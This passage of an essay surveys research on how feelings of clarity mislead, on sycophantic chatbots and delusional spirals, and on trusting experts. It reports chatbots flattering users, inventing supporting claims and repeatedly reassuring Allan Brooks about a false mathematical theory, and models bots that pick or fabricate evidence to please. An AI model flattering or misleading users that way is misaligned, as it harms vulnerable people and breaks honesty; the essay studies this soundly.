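Nguyen called the manipulation of clarity a form of epistemic seduction, which gets people to accept something by manipulating the pleasant signals of successful thinking. Epistemic intimidation instead makes people afraid or uncomfortable to think otherwise. An intimidated person may keep private doubts, whereas a seduced person may feel she reached the conclusion freely. Selection for approval should favour seduction, because people rarely give a thumbs-up to a reply that scares them out of disagreeing.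 Selection for engagement could favour either, since frightened people may keep watching.

### Conspiracy theories and learning outcomes

Nguyen's first case study draws on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella into the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. In their account, Limbaugh presented politics as a life-or-death struggle between his side and its malevolent enemies, who controlled the media and the universities. Listeners who accepted this could easily explain why apparently sincere people disagreed with them. They could also dismiss criticism of Limbaugh. If he predicted that journalists would accuse him of falsehoods, the accusation confirmed his prediction. Nguyen added that explaining the accusation away is easy and satisfying, so evidence that should have reopened the question instead renews the listener's sense of clarity. He did not think that every conspiracy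 theory is false, since people do sometimes conspire.

The other case study is about bureaucracy. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered test scores into a database that linked each course to official learning outcomes, such as critical thinking and moral reflection. The database linked these to the department's outcomes, then to the university's outcomes, and finally to its core values. When he entered his students' scores, the figures changed at every level. He could see exactly how his course served the university's mission and could justify it in terms that administrators would accept at once. But someone who enjoys how easy this is may never ask whether a multiple-choice test can measure critical thinking.

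The historian Theodore Porter, on whom Nguyen relied, observed that putting a judgement into numbers removes context but makes the judgement easy to share and combine with others, which large organisations need. This becomes a problem when people use a convenient number to answer questions it doesn't fit, as when a student judges her whole education by her grade average. A teacher who objects that the scores miss something important is at a disadvantage, because her point takes longer to explain and has no place in the database. Her colleagues may even think her less competent for that reason.

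Metrics can also change what people want. *Value Capture* (2024) opens with a European holiday that a relative of Nguyen's took with two friends. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen guessed that they had never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera or dinner. He used "value capture" for cases in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and those versions take over her practical reasoning. Likes on Twitter, citation counts and school rankings can all have this effect. Counting steps as a rough guide to exercise is not value capture if the person still checks the count against what she wanted from exercise.

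Value capture can do damage that Goodhart's law does not describe. When the statistic the Bank of England favoured became unreliable in the 1970s, officials could notice because they still cared about the economy behind it. If they had come to care only about the statistic, they would have had nothing to check it against. Repeated exposure could therefore change a person's judgement through value capture, as premise 5 requires. The holiday story illustrates such a change but doesn't establish how common it is, and John and Shelley might reply that they had always preferred exercise to opera.

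### Can selection do a manipulator's work?

Nguyen imagined a manipulator to work out how clarity could be faked, but he did not think the danger requires one. He compared dangerous environments for thinking with dangerous physical ones, which include minefields but also crumbling ruins and Mars, which nobody designed to harm people. *Hostile Epistemology* adds the example of junk food. A company that wants only profit may try many recipes and keep the ones that sell best. It can end up exploiting people's weakness for sugar and salt without intending to.

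Nguyen drew on the philosophers Ruth Millikan and A. W. Eaton to explain how an unplanned effect can still be part of an object's function. On this view, an effect is part of the function if people keep reproducing the object because of that effect. Suppose an accountant invents a measure for bookkeeping, and other institutions copy it because it makes everything seem clear. Seductiveness is then part of the measure's function, even though the accountant never thought of it.

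Training on ratings could work in the same way. If users prefer explanations that give them a feeling of clarity, and can't tell whether it is justified, training will make such explanations more common because they produce that feeling. Nguyen advised his imaginary manipulator to avoid subjects like bridge-building, where bad theories make bridges fall down, and to work on moral or complicated social questions, where mistakes are harder to see. Training could concentrate false clarity in the same subjects without anyone intending it, because falsely clear explanations will keep getting good ratings for longest on questions where users can't test the answers.

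The analogy fails in some respects. A manipulator can ignore the truth completely, whereas AI developers also reward correct answers where they can check them. A manipulator also has a reason to hide evidence of error, for example by teaching followers to distrust outsiders. Selecting single replies for approval creates no general incentive to hide such evidence, although selecting for return visits might. When an audience grows wary, a manipulator can change tactics at once, but a training process will respond only if the wariness affects people's ratings.

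Nguyen's argument therefore doesn't require a manipulator, but without one it needs evidence that selection rewards explanations that feel clear. A misleading explanation that merely happens to feel clear is still a hazard, but there is no reason to expect stronger optimisation to produce more like it.

### How far to trust the feeling

One objection is that clarity is usually a fair guide to truth. People find a subject easy to think about partly because they have experience with it, and experience tends to make them more accurate. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whose work Nguyen cited, concluded from a Bayesian analysis that this ease, known as fluency, is a good guide to truth when a person's surroundings contain more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises.

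A feeling of clarity can be a good guide to whether an explanation is sound, but optimisation could make it less reliable, even when most explanations are sound. Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman reads 100 explanations, 80 sound and 20 flawed. If 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones feel clear to her, 78 will feel clear, of which 72 will be sound. An explanation that feels clear is then about 92% likely to be sound, compared with 80% for one picked at random.

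Now suppose that 80% of the explanations a reader sees are sound, and that someone polishes the flawed ones until they feel clear as often as the sound ones. An explanation that feels clear is then 80% likely to be sound, the same as any other, so the feeling doesn't help her tell them apart. If the flawed ones feel clear 95% of the time, and the sound ones only 70% of the time because they have to include awkward facts, an explanation that feels clear is only about 75% likely to be sound. She would do better to pick one at random than to trust the feeling.

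Nguyen recommended learning to be suspicious of ideas that are too pleasing, much as many people have learned to distrust food that tastes a little too good. But others can exploit this rule too. Nguyen had grown wary of slick, TED-style talks, and then noticed a flood of videos in which someone speaks plainly to a webcam in a basement. He concluded that people with limited time are in an endless arms race, in which each new rule of thumb works until somebody learns to game it.

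The drawback of this reply is that if people can exploit every stopping rule, being exploitable is not a special fault of clarity, and a general argument cannot identify which rules are failing now. The argument does weaken the case for blaming people who were misled. Nguyen held that people are responsible for responding to signs of error, but not for needing shortcuts. They may also miss those signs through no fault of their own.

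### When people try to explain

People can also test the feeling by trying to explain what they think they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, and on average their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

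The illusion was more than general overconfidence. When the researchers asked about the plots of films or procedures such as baking, people's ratings of their own understanding fell much less after they tried to explain them. One suggested reason is that people can see many of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how it works. Another is that they seldom have to explain devices, so they seldom discover that they can't.

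The experiments show that people can feel they understand something when they don't, even when nobody has tried to produce that feeling. They don't show that the feeling stopped anyone from learning more. Most people only need to know how to use a zip, and someone who has never tried to find out how it works may have spent her time well.

### Finished answers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI tools could mislead even scientists, whose methods require them to test explanations. They looked at proposals for using AI to summarise research, stand in for human participants, analyse large datasets and evaluate papers. Scientists who relied on such tools might think they understood more than they did. They might also believe they were considering every possible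 hypothesis when they were considering only those the tools could test, or treat the tools as neutral when they reflected particular points of view. Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists could come to produce more research while understanding less. The article drew on earlier research to warn of these illusions, and did not measure how often scientists fall for them.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the worry to everyone who uses language models. A search engine gives a list of documents to compare, while a language model gives a single finished answer. They used the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They noted that people commonly treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy.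 In a mock-trial study, for example, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues held that Epistemia does harm even when the answers are correct, because people still skip evaluating them. This goes beyond Nguyen's worry that people will stop before they find the flaws, since a correct answer may have none. It is also harder to defend, because someone who looks up a train time and simply believes it has skipped the evaluation too, and usually loses nothing. For skipping it to be harmful when the answer is true, it must have some other effect, such as making her less able to catch a false answer later.

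They traced the problem to the models themselves, which they said have no internal means of forming or checking beliefs. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accepted the warning but rejected this diagnosis. They objected that it compares a person supported by colleagues, instruments and institutions with a language model on its own. A telescope doesn't perceive anything, they noted, but astronomers can still learn from it because they have ways of checking and interpreting what it shows.

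Cabitza and Colombo used the term "eikotic closure" for presenting a plausible answer as if it were a final result, and they blamed this partly on how the product is designed to look and behave. As an example, they described two doctors who use the same model. One asks it a question and reads the answer. The other uses a version that retrieves passages from an accredited clinical guideline, keeps them visually separate from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. She must verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record.

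Their example makes it plausible that people stop inquiring sooner when an answer looks finished than when it shows its gaps, though they did not test this on real doctors. If they are right, companies could reduce the problem by making those gaps visible, without building a model that understands more. But people may prefer answers that look finished, and a company that chooses designs by user approval would then tend to keep the one that stops users from looking further.

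### Accepting what one does not understand

Unclear claims can also end inquiry. *Stupefying* (Deigan, 2022) examined cases in which people accept a statement without understanding it. In 1928 Eben Byers was injured in a fall on a train, and his doctor recommended Radithor, a tonic made of radium salts and water. One of its promoters claimed that alpha rays set up "revitalizing forces" in the glands. Byers probably had only the vaguest idea what such claims meant, so he was poorly placed to object to them. He drank about 1,400 bottles over two years, and his jaw eventually came off.

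Deigan gave several reasons people may let a confusing statement pass, which complicates Nguyen's account, in which confusion prompts people to investigate further. Asking for an explanation takes time, reveals ignorance and can look like a challenge to the speaker. In one study of medical consent, a hospital patient, Mrs B., pretended to understand parts of what a researcher told her because she didn't want him to think she was stupid. The researcher had not meant to confuse her and thought she was very well informed.

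Once people have accepted a claim they don't understand, a speaker can use it to support one they do understand. For example, a speaker might argue that because the rays revitalise the glands, drinking the tonic must be good for you. In what Deigan called the "Guru's Gambit", a speaker uses impressive gibberish to suggest special knowledge and then offers advice that the audience can follow. Listeners have trouble objecting to the gibberish because they don't understand it.

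Deigan did not conclude that people should refuse everything they don't understand. A patient can sensibly accept her doctor's account of how a thyroid drug works if she has good reason to trust the doctor, even though she doesn't understand much of the biochemistry. Students often have to accept and repeat unfamiliar ideas before they grasp them. Ending an inquiry early can be reasonable when the source is reliable, although a novice may find it hard to tell which experts are reliable.

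A chatbot removes some of the reasons Mrs B. kept quiet. Users can ask it to explain the same point ten times without embarrassment, and it replies within seconds. This should help them when the explanations are sound, but each unsound one may replace their confusion with a false feeling of clarity.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto with no history of mental illness. That May, after watching a video about pi with his young son, he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Later in the conversation, he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the chatbot praised the remark as insightful.

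Over the next three weeks, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. Together they developed a supposed theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers could emerge and change over time. The chatbot suggested uses for the theory in one field after another, and said a simulation had shown that it could break encryption that protects data around the world. Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies to warn them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who examined some of the material for the newspaper, said the material blurred precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

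The conversations offered both pleasures that Nguyen described. An idea seemed to fall into place, and then it seemed to explain almost everything. Praise made each step more rewarding. Brooks was not a mathematician, so he had to take much of the technical material on trust, as Byers did with alpha rays. The case cannot show which influence mattered most, because they came together in the same replies.

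Brooks's case also does not fit the simplest version of the clarity argument, because he did not stop asking questions. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. His inquiry failed because he kept taking his doubts to the chatbot that had made the claims, and constant agreement can raise confidence in a false belief even in someone who reasons well.

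Brooks finally described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be real. But when the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue his ChatGPT conversation from partway through, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Brooks may have got a better answer from Gemini because he had started a new conversation, without the previous three weeks of messages.

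## How constant agreement can mislead even a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argued in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that good reasoning might not have saved Allan Brooks. They built a mathematical model of a user who makes no errors of inference, and found that a chatbot's agreement could still make her almost certain of something false.

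The modelled user is an "ideal Bayesian", meaning she changes her confidence by exactly the amount the laws of probability require, given the evidence and what she assumes about its source.

### The model

The user and a chatbot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the true answer is always the same, and here it will be "safe". Each round of conversation has four steps:

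1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws a few pieces of relevant data. The researchers compare these to the day's headlines, which might report that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, or that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot.
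3. The bot chooses one piece of data to mention.
4. The user revises her confidence in light of the reply, and the next round begins.

The bot has two strategies. Under the impartial strategy, it picks a piece of data at random and reports it accurately. Under the sycophantic strategy, it makes whichever claim would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the claim. The bot's rate of sycophancy, π, is the chance that it follows the sycophantic strategy in any given round, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

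The bot has no goal of convincing the user of anything and no access to the true answer. If she calls vaccines dangerous in one round and safe in the next, the bot supports each view in turn. A lasting false belief can arise only because her opinions shape the replies and the replies shape her later opinions.

Chandra and colleagues call rising confidence in the false answer a delusional spiral. The spiral is catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer before the conversation ends. The threshold represents the point where someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

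### A worked example

In the main simulations, the user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, and the bot draws two pieces of data each round. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer, that vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance of favouring the false one, that they are dangerous. If vaccines were dangerous, the data would favour "dangerous" with a 3/5 chance and "safe" with a 2/5 chance.

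Suppose the bot always flatters but states only facts, and the user believes it is impartial. An impartial source would give her a misleading fact, meaning a true one that favours the false answer, 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the flattering bot has two facts to choose from and presents one that favours her view if either does. Both favour the truth with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she receives a misleading fact 64% of the time.

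A fact that favours "dangerous" is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.6 divided by 0.4). The user therefore multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by 1.5 when she hears one, and divides them by 1.5 when she hears a fact that favours "safe". Opposing facts cancel out, so only the difference in their numbers matters. If she starts at even odds and hears 12 more facts for "dangerous" than for "safe", her odds on the false claim are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, which is above 99% confidence.

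The bot also flatters her when she is right. If she says that vaccines are safe, it gives her a misleading fact only when both of its facts are misleading, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If *q* is her current confidence in the false answer, then

chance of a misleading fact = 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

At 50% confidence, this chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial source, so on average she starts by moving towards the truth. The chance reaches one half when *q* is 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. Above that level, the next fact is more likely to push her further into error than to bring her back. (A step up adds fewer percentage points near certainty than a step down removes, so her average confidence in percentage terms starts to rise only above about 86%.)

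A run of bad luck can push some users past this turning point, and the replies then tend to keep them there. The table gives the chance, calculated from the same settings, that a user eventually becomes 99% confident in the false answer.

| Starting confidence in the false answer | Flattering but factual bot | Impartial source |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 77% | 57% | 3% |
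| 88% | 80% | 6% |

The other 85% of users who start at 50% become ever more confident in the truth. A flattering bot can therefore help most people and still seriously harm a minority, and an experiment's average results may not show that harm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reported averages when it found that a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate overall.

### What the simulations found

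Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They began with a user who believes the bot is impartial and a bot that may invent facts. Catastrophic spirals were very rare at π = 0. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the user gets no real information about vaccines and so is as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one.

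Invented facts could mislead her even without flattery. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested a bot that made random claims regardless of her opinion, as often as the other bot flattered her. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every value of π above zero. Both kinds of false claim shift her confidence, but a flattering one also makes her more likely to voice an opinion that attracts further support.

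The researchers then tried two remedies. Restricting the bot to facts reduced the rate of catastrophic spirals, but even at a sycophancy rate of π = 0.1, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot. They also tried telling the user that the bot might be flattering her. This informed user starts out considering every value of π equally likely, then estimates both π and the answer to her question as the conversation goes on. She had far fewer catastrophic spirals, though still more than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. With both remedies combined, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot when π was 0.2 or higher.

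Real users have also continued to spiral after coming to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

### Why a moderate flatterer can be more dangerous

When the bot can invent facts, the informed user is most likely to be misled at intermediate values of π. If π is low, most replies are impartial and lead her to the truth. If π is high, the replies follow her opinions so closely that she soon notices and gives them little weight, so her belief stays near 50%. At intermediate values, the bot gives enough impartial replies for her to keep learning from it, and enough flattering ones to mislead her in some conversations.

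This pattern disappears when the bot may state only facts. The informed user's rate of catastrophic spirals then keeps rising with π, and the factual bot misleads her more often than the inventing one does. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect when the bot uses selected facts. The worked example supports this. An inventing bot that always flatters never contradicts her, but a factual one has to contradict her 36% of the time when she voices the false view and 16% of the time when she voices the true one, which makes it look more honest than it is.

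A user who knew which bot she faced would be much safer. Suppose she knows that it always flatters and never makes things up. When it supports her claim that vaccines are dangerous, she should multiply her odds by only about 1.31 (0.84/0.64), since such a bot can usually find something to support either view. When it contradicts her, she should divide them by 2.25 (0.36/0.16), because it must have found nothing to support her view. If she does this, she moves towards the truth on average, however confident she is. The informed user in the simulations is less safe because she has to infer the bot's habits from the same replies that she uses to judge vaccines.

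### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to a result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can sway a rational person who knows that the persuader chose the evidence to suit himself. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she would acquit everyone.

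The prosecutor can choose which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result. His best plan is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows both that only 30% are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

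However, the prosecutor cannot shift the judge's beliefs on average. A rational person's average belief after seeing evidence must equal her belief before seeing it. The judge ends up thinking guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases out of 100 and impossible in the other 40, which averages to her original 30%. She also makes no more mistakes than she would without the evidence. She would then acquit everyone and free 30 guilty people, whereas now she convicts 30 innocent ones.

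The same rule limits how often a bot can mislead an informed user. If she understands the bot's possible strategies correctly, she should be wrong at most one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. Since she starts at 50%, at most about 1% of such users can become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous when they are safe, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considers possible. That share can be higher at some values of π only if it is lower at others. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase would affect many people if a billion used the product.

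The prosecutor differs from the bot in intent. He wants the same verdict in every case and designs his investigation to get it, whereas the bot supports whatever view the user has just expressed. In both cases, though, someone can know how a source selects its evidence and still reach a false conclusion because of that selection.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic bot. This claim is too strong for the user who believes the bot is impartial. She assigns zero probability to flattery, so she cannot learn about it however often the bot agrees with her. She reasons flawlessly, but from a false assumption that many real people would not make. The informed user is a fairer test of rationality, and she rarely ends up misled.

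Also, unlike real people, neither user can end the conversation or consult anyone else. If the user in the worked example also hears one fact each round from an impartial outside source, the turning point moves from 71% to about 92%. With two such facts a round, she does not drift further into error on average at any level of confidence. This works only if the outside facts are impartial and she gives them the same weight as the bot's. A friend who has asked a similar chatbot a similar question would not count as an impartial source.

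How the user voices her opinions also matters. In the model, a user who is 60% confident in the false answer still argues for the true one 40% of the time, and the bot's agreement then helps move her back towards it. Many people would instead keep voicing the view they find more likely. In the worked example, this would lower the turning point from 71% to 50% and raise the share of users who end up 99% sure of the false answer from 15% to about 27%. A user who only asked neutral questions would give the bot no opinion to agree with.

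The researchers chose their numbers arbitrarily, though they tried to keep them plausible. They report that starting the user closer to the truth, or requiring more confidence before a spiral counts as catastrophic, lowers all the rates without changing how the conditions compare. Restricting the bot to true statements helps less when it has more facts to choose from each round. With two facts, it can support the false answer 64% of the time, but with ten it could do so more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.6^10), so the restriction would achieve little. In the model, however, every round brings new, independent facts, whereas a real chatbot may repeat one point in different words, which a rational user should not count twice.

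It is also hard to say what π would be for a real chatbot. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that put sycophancy at 50% to 70% across several leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that, in the same study, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user disagreed in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks its evidence to please someone, which is what π represents.

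The simplest objection to the model is that most beliefs are not answers to yes-or-no questions. Brooks's theory grew as the conversation went on, and a model with two fixed answers cannot represent that. The news site The Decoder called the study's distance from real conditions its biggest caveat, and noted that the study leaves open how often such spirals happen.

### Other models of agreement

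Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion with a simpler bot that can handle any number of hypotheses. When the user states a hypothesis, the bot generates examples as if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes them for independent evidence about the world, so she becomes more confident in the hypothesis partly because she stated it.

Their proof uses the rule that limited the prosecutor. Suppose a user gives hypothesis A a 70% chance and hypothesis B a 30% chance, and states each one that often. The bot then draws its examples from A and B in the same proportions, which is the mixture she expected from the world. Across many such users, the average belief therefore stays the same however long they talk, but each user grows more certain of one hypothesis or the other. If the users start at 50%, half of them end up certain of the false hypothesis, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations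 of a bot that always flatters and is allowed to make things up.

Batista and Griffiths's bot bases its replies only on the user's own hypothesis, so its users get no closer to the truth on average, but the factual bot in the worked example has to report real data and moves most users towards the truth. Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction on 557 people looking for a hidden rule about numbers. As they expected, participants grew more confident when shown confirming examples.

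Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrowed their methods from physics. They describe the user's confidence by *H*, the logarithm of her odds on the false view, which is zero when she is undecided. In the simplest version, without outside evidence, it changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

The first term pushes her further in the direction she already leans. Its strength *a* is how much the assistant echoes her multiplied by how much she likes flattery, so there is no push if either is zero. The second term pulls her back to the middle with a strength that depends on *r*. sinh *H* is close to *H* when *H* is small but grows much faster when *H* is large, so the pull eventually stops her from moving further.

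If *a* is below 2*r*, she returns to indecision. Above that threshold, even a slight lean grows until she strongly favours one side. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, for example, she settles at about 90% confidence in either the true view or the false one. Chandra and colleagues' model has no such safe level of agreement, since even π = 0.1 raised the rate of catastrophic spirals. The models differ because Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti give their user a pull back towards indecision. A strict Bayesian has no such pull, because she changes her mind only when she receives evidence.

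The models' results are more similar for factual evidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that strong, authentic evidence can correct a user's false belief. But if the assistant selects true evidence to match the user's current view, that evidence becomes part of the feedback loop and makes the false belief harder to correct.

In a sequel, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti simulated users in a social network, where each user is also drawn towards her neighbours' views. When everyone talked to a flattering assistant, the users kept their false belief. They abandoned it when the researchers gave a few of the best-connected positions to "teachers", who ignore their neighbours' opinions and always move towards the truth at a steady speed. The model therefore assumes that some people can reliably learn the truth.

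In all of these models, the researchers fix how strongly the bot tends to agree. Ghosh and colleagues describe another model, by Gallacher, in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. Spirals develop faster in that model, and sycophancy can emerge from the exchange itself. Its chatbot is therefore more like a product that developers train on approval.

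Each of these models is built on the assumption that the bot's replies depend on the user's opinion and that she gives them weight, so they don't confirm one another as separate experiments would. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for this two-way influence in chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. About 15% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with about 29% of the chatbots'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This supports the loop, but only among people who had already shown delusional thinking, and it doesn't rule out causes outside the conversation.

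Real chat logs also contain a kind of flattery that the Bayesian models leave out. In the conversations examined by *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or her ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that his latest insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. An ideal Bayesian would hardly change her mind because of such praise, since a chatbot that praises everything would praise a bad idea too. If real people are swayed by it, they are vulnerable in a way these models do not measure.

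## When relying on others weakens one's own judgement

In the models of constant agreement, the user hears evidence, even if the bot picks it to please her. But people also accept many answers without seeing evidence, because the source is better informed than they are. According to the argument from dependence, this becomes dangerous when selection for approval has shaped the source. Relying on better-informed sources is usually sensible, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why these sources are different.

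### The case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed beliefs he held without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He could have investigated any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. Because he had struggled with first-year calculus, he also thought he might never be able to follow the case for relativity.

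Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose Ann has studied whether a drug works and Ben has not. Ben may have good reasons to think that Ann has good reasons for her view, such as knowing that she did the necessary research. His reasons are evidence about Ann, not the drug. According to Hardwig, these reasons justify Ben's belief even if he could never have done the research and would not understand it. If they did not, he argued, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

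Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig called this a romantic ideal, and thought anyone who followed it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson can object to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether the objection is good, so the layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to him.

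Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. They were all experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. A physicist who lived long enough to do it all alone would have finished with an obsolete result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or such knowledge belongs to the group and not to any of its members.

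He made an important exception for laypeople who think an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. They can reasonably refuse to defer, because they cannot test the expert's arguments and have to judge the person instead. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments and will discover a colleague's bias.

### How a novice can choose between experts

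Hardwig admitted that a layperson may have no rational way to choose when the best experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two rivals:

1. the arguments each expert gives
2. how many other experts agree with each
3. appraisals of the two by other experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. signs that either has an interest in the answer
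5. their track records.

Novices usually can't assess an expert's arguments directly, but they can notice how a debate between experts goes. If one expert answers every objection and her rival leaves several unanswered, she probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers may also suggest that she has thought about the objections before, but Goldman considered this a much weaker sign because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses answer the same way.

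Counting the experts on each side can mislead too. A guru may have thousands of followers who believe whatever he believes, and their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman made this precise with probabilities. Suppose one expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. A second expert, Y, who also believes H adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

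If Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the two probabilities are equal and a novice should ignore Y. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denied that this principle holds in general and argued that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. One objection to the principle is that followers may have chosen their guru for good reasons, in which case the size of his following would be some evidence of his quality.

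Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence novices have for judging experts. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see for themselves. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer that she knows something they don't. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it is working again. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. Goldman still described his conclusion as mixed, because novices often have no access to the records. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to investigate the expert witnesses.

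### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that a person who has found an expert should give her own opinion no weight. Under this "preemption thesis", as Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons instead of adding to them. The thesis applies when she conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely than working things out herself to give her a belief that will survive her own later reflection. Zagzebski counted even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense.

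Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of deferring to an expert. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a novice about 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 42, and the expert will be right on about 36 of those. If the novice always defers, she will be right about 90% of the time. If she instead backs herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy will fall to about 75%.

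However, the novice's own opinion still has some value. When she and the authority agree, they are right 93% of the time, so if she ignores her own view, she will be slightly less confident than she should be. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption, in which an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons, causes particular trouble in cases of agreement. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's explanation of why it is rational. Zagzebski adapted that explanation from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and the paper argues that authority over beliefs works differently.

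Zagzebski argued that people have to trust their own faculties to avoid inner conflict, and that consistency then requires them to trust others whose faculties are similar. Baril doubted this because a reward for trusting oneself, such as a cupcake, would give nobody a reason to trust someone else, and she saw avoiding inner conflict as the same kind of reward. She also thought some people might live better by working out their moral and religious beliefs for themselves.

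Preemption also makes it harder to notice when an authority stops deserving trust. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice prescribes 4,000 pills a day, her patient should stop deferring to her. To do so, he needs some judgement of his own that her advice has not replaced.

### Autonomy without isolation

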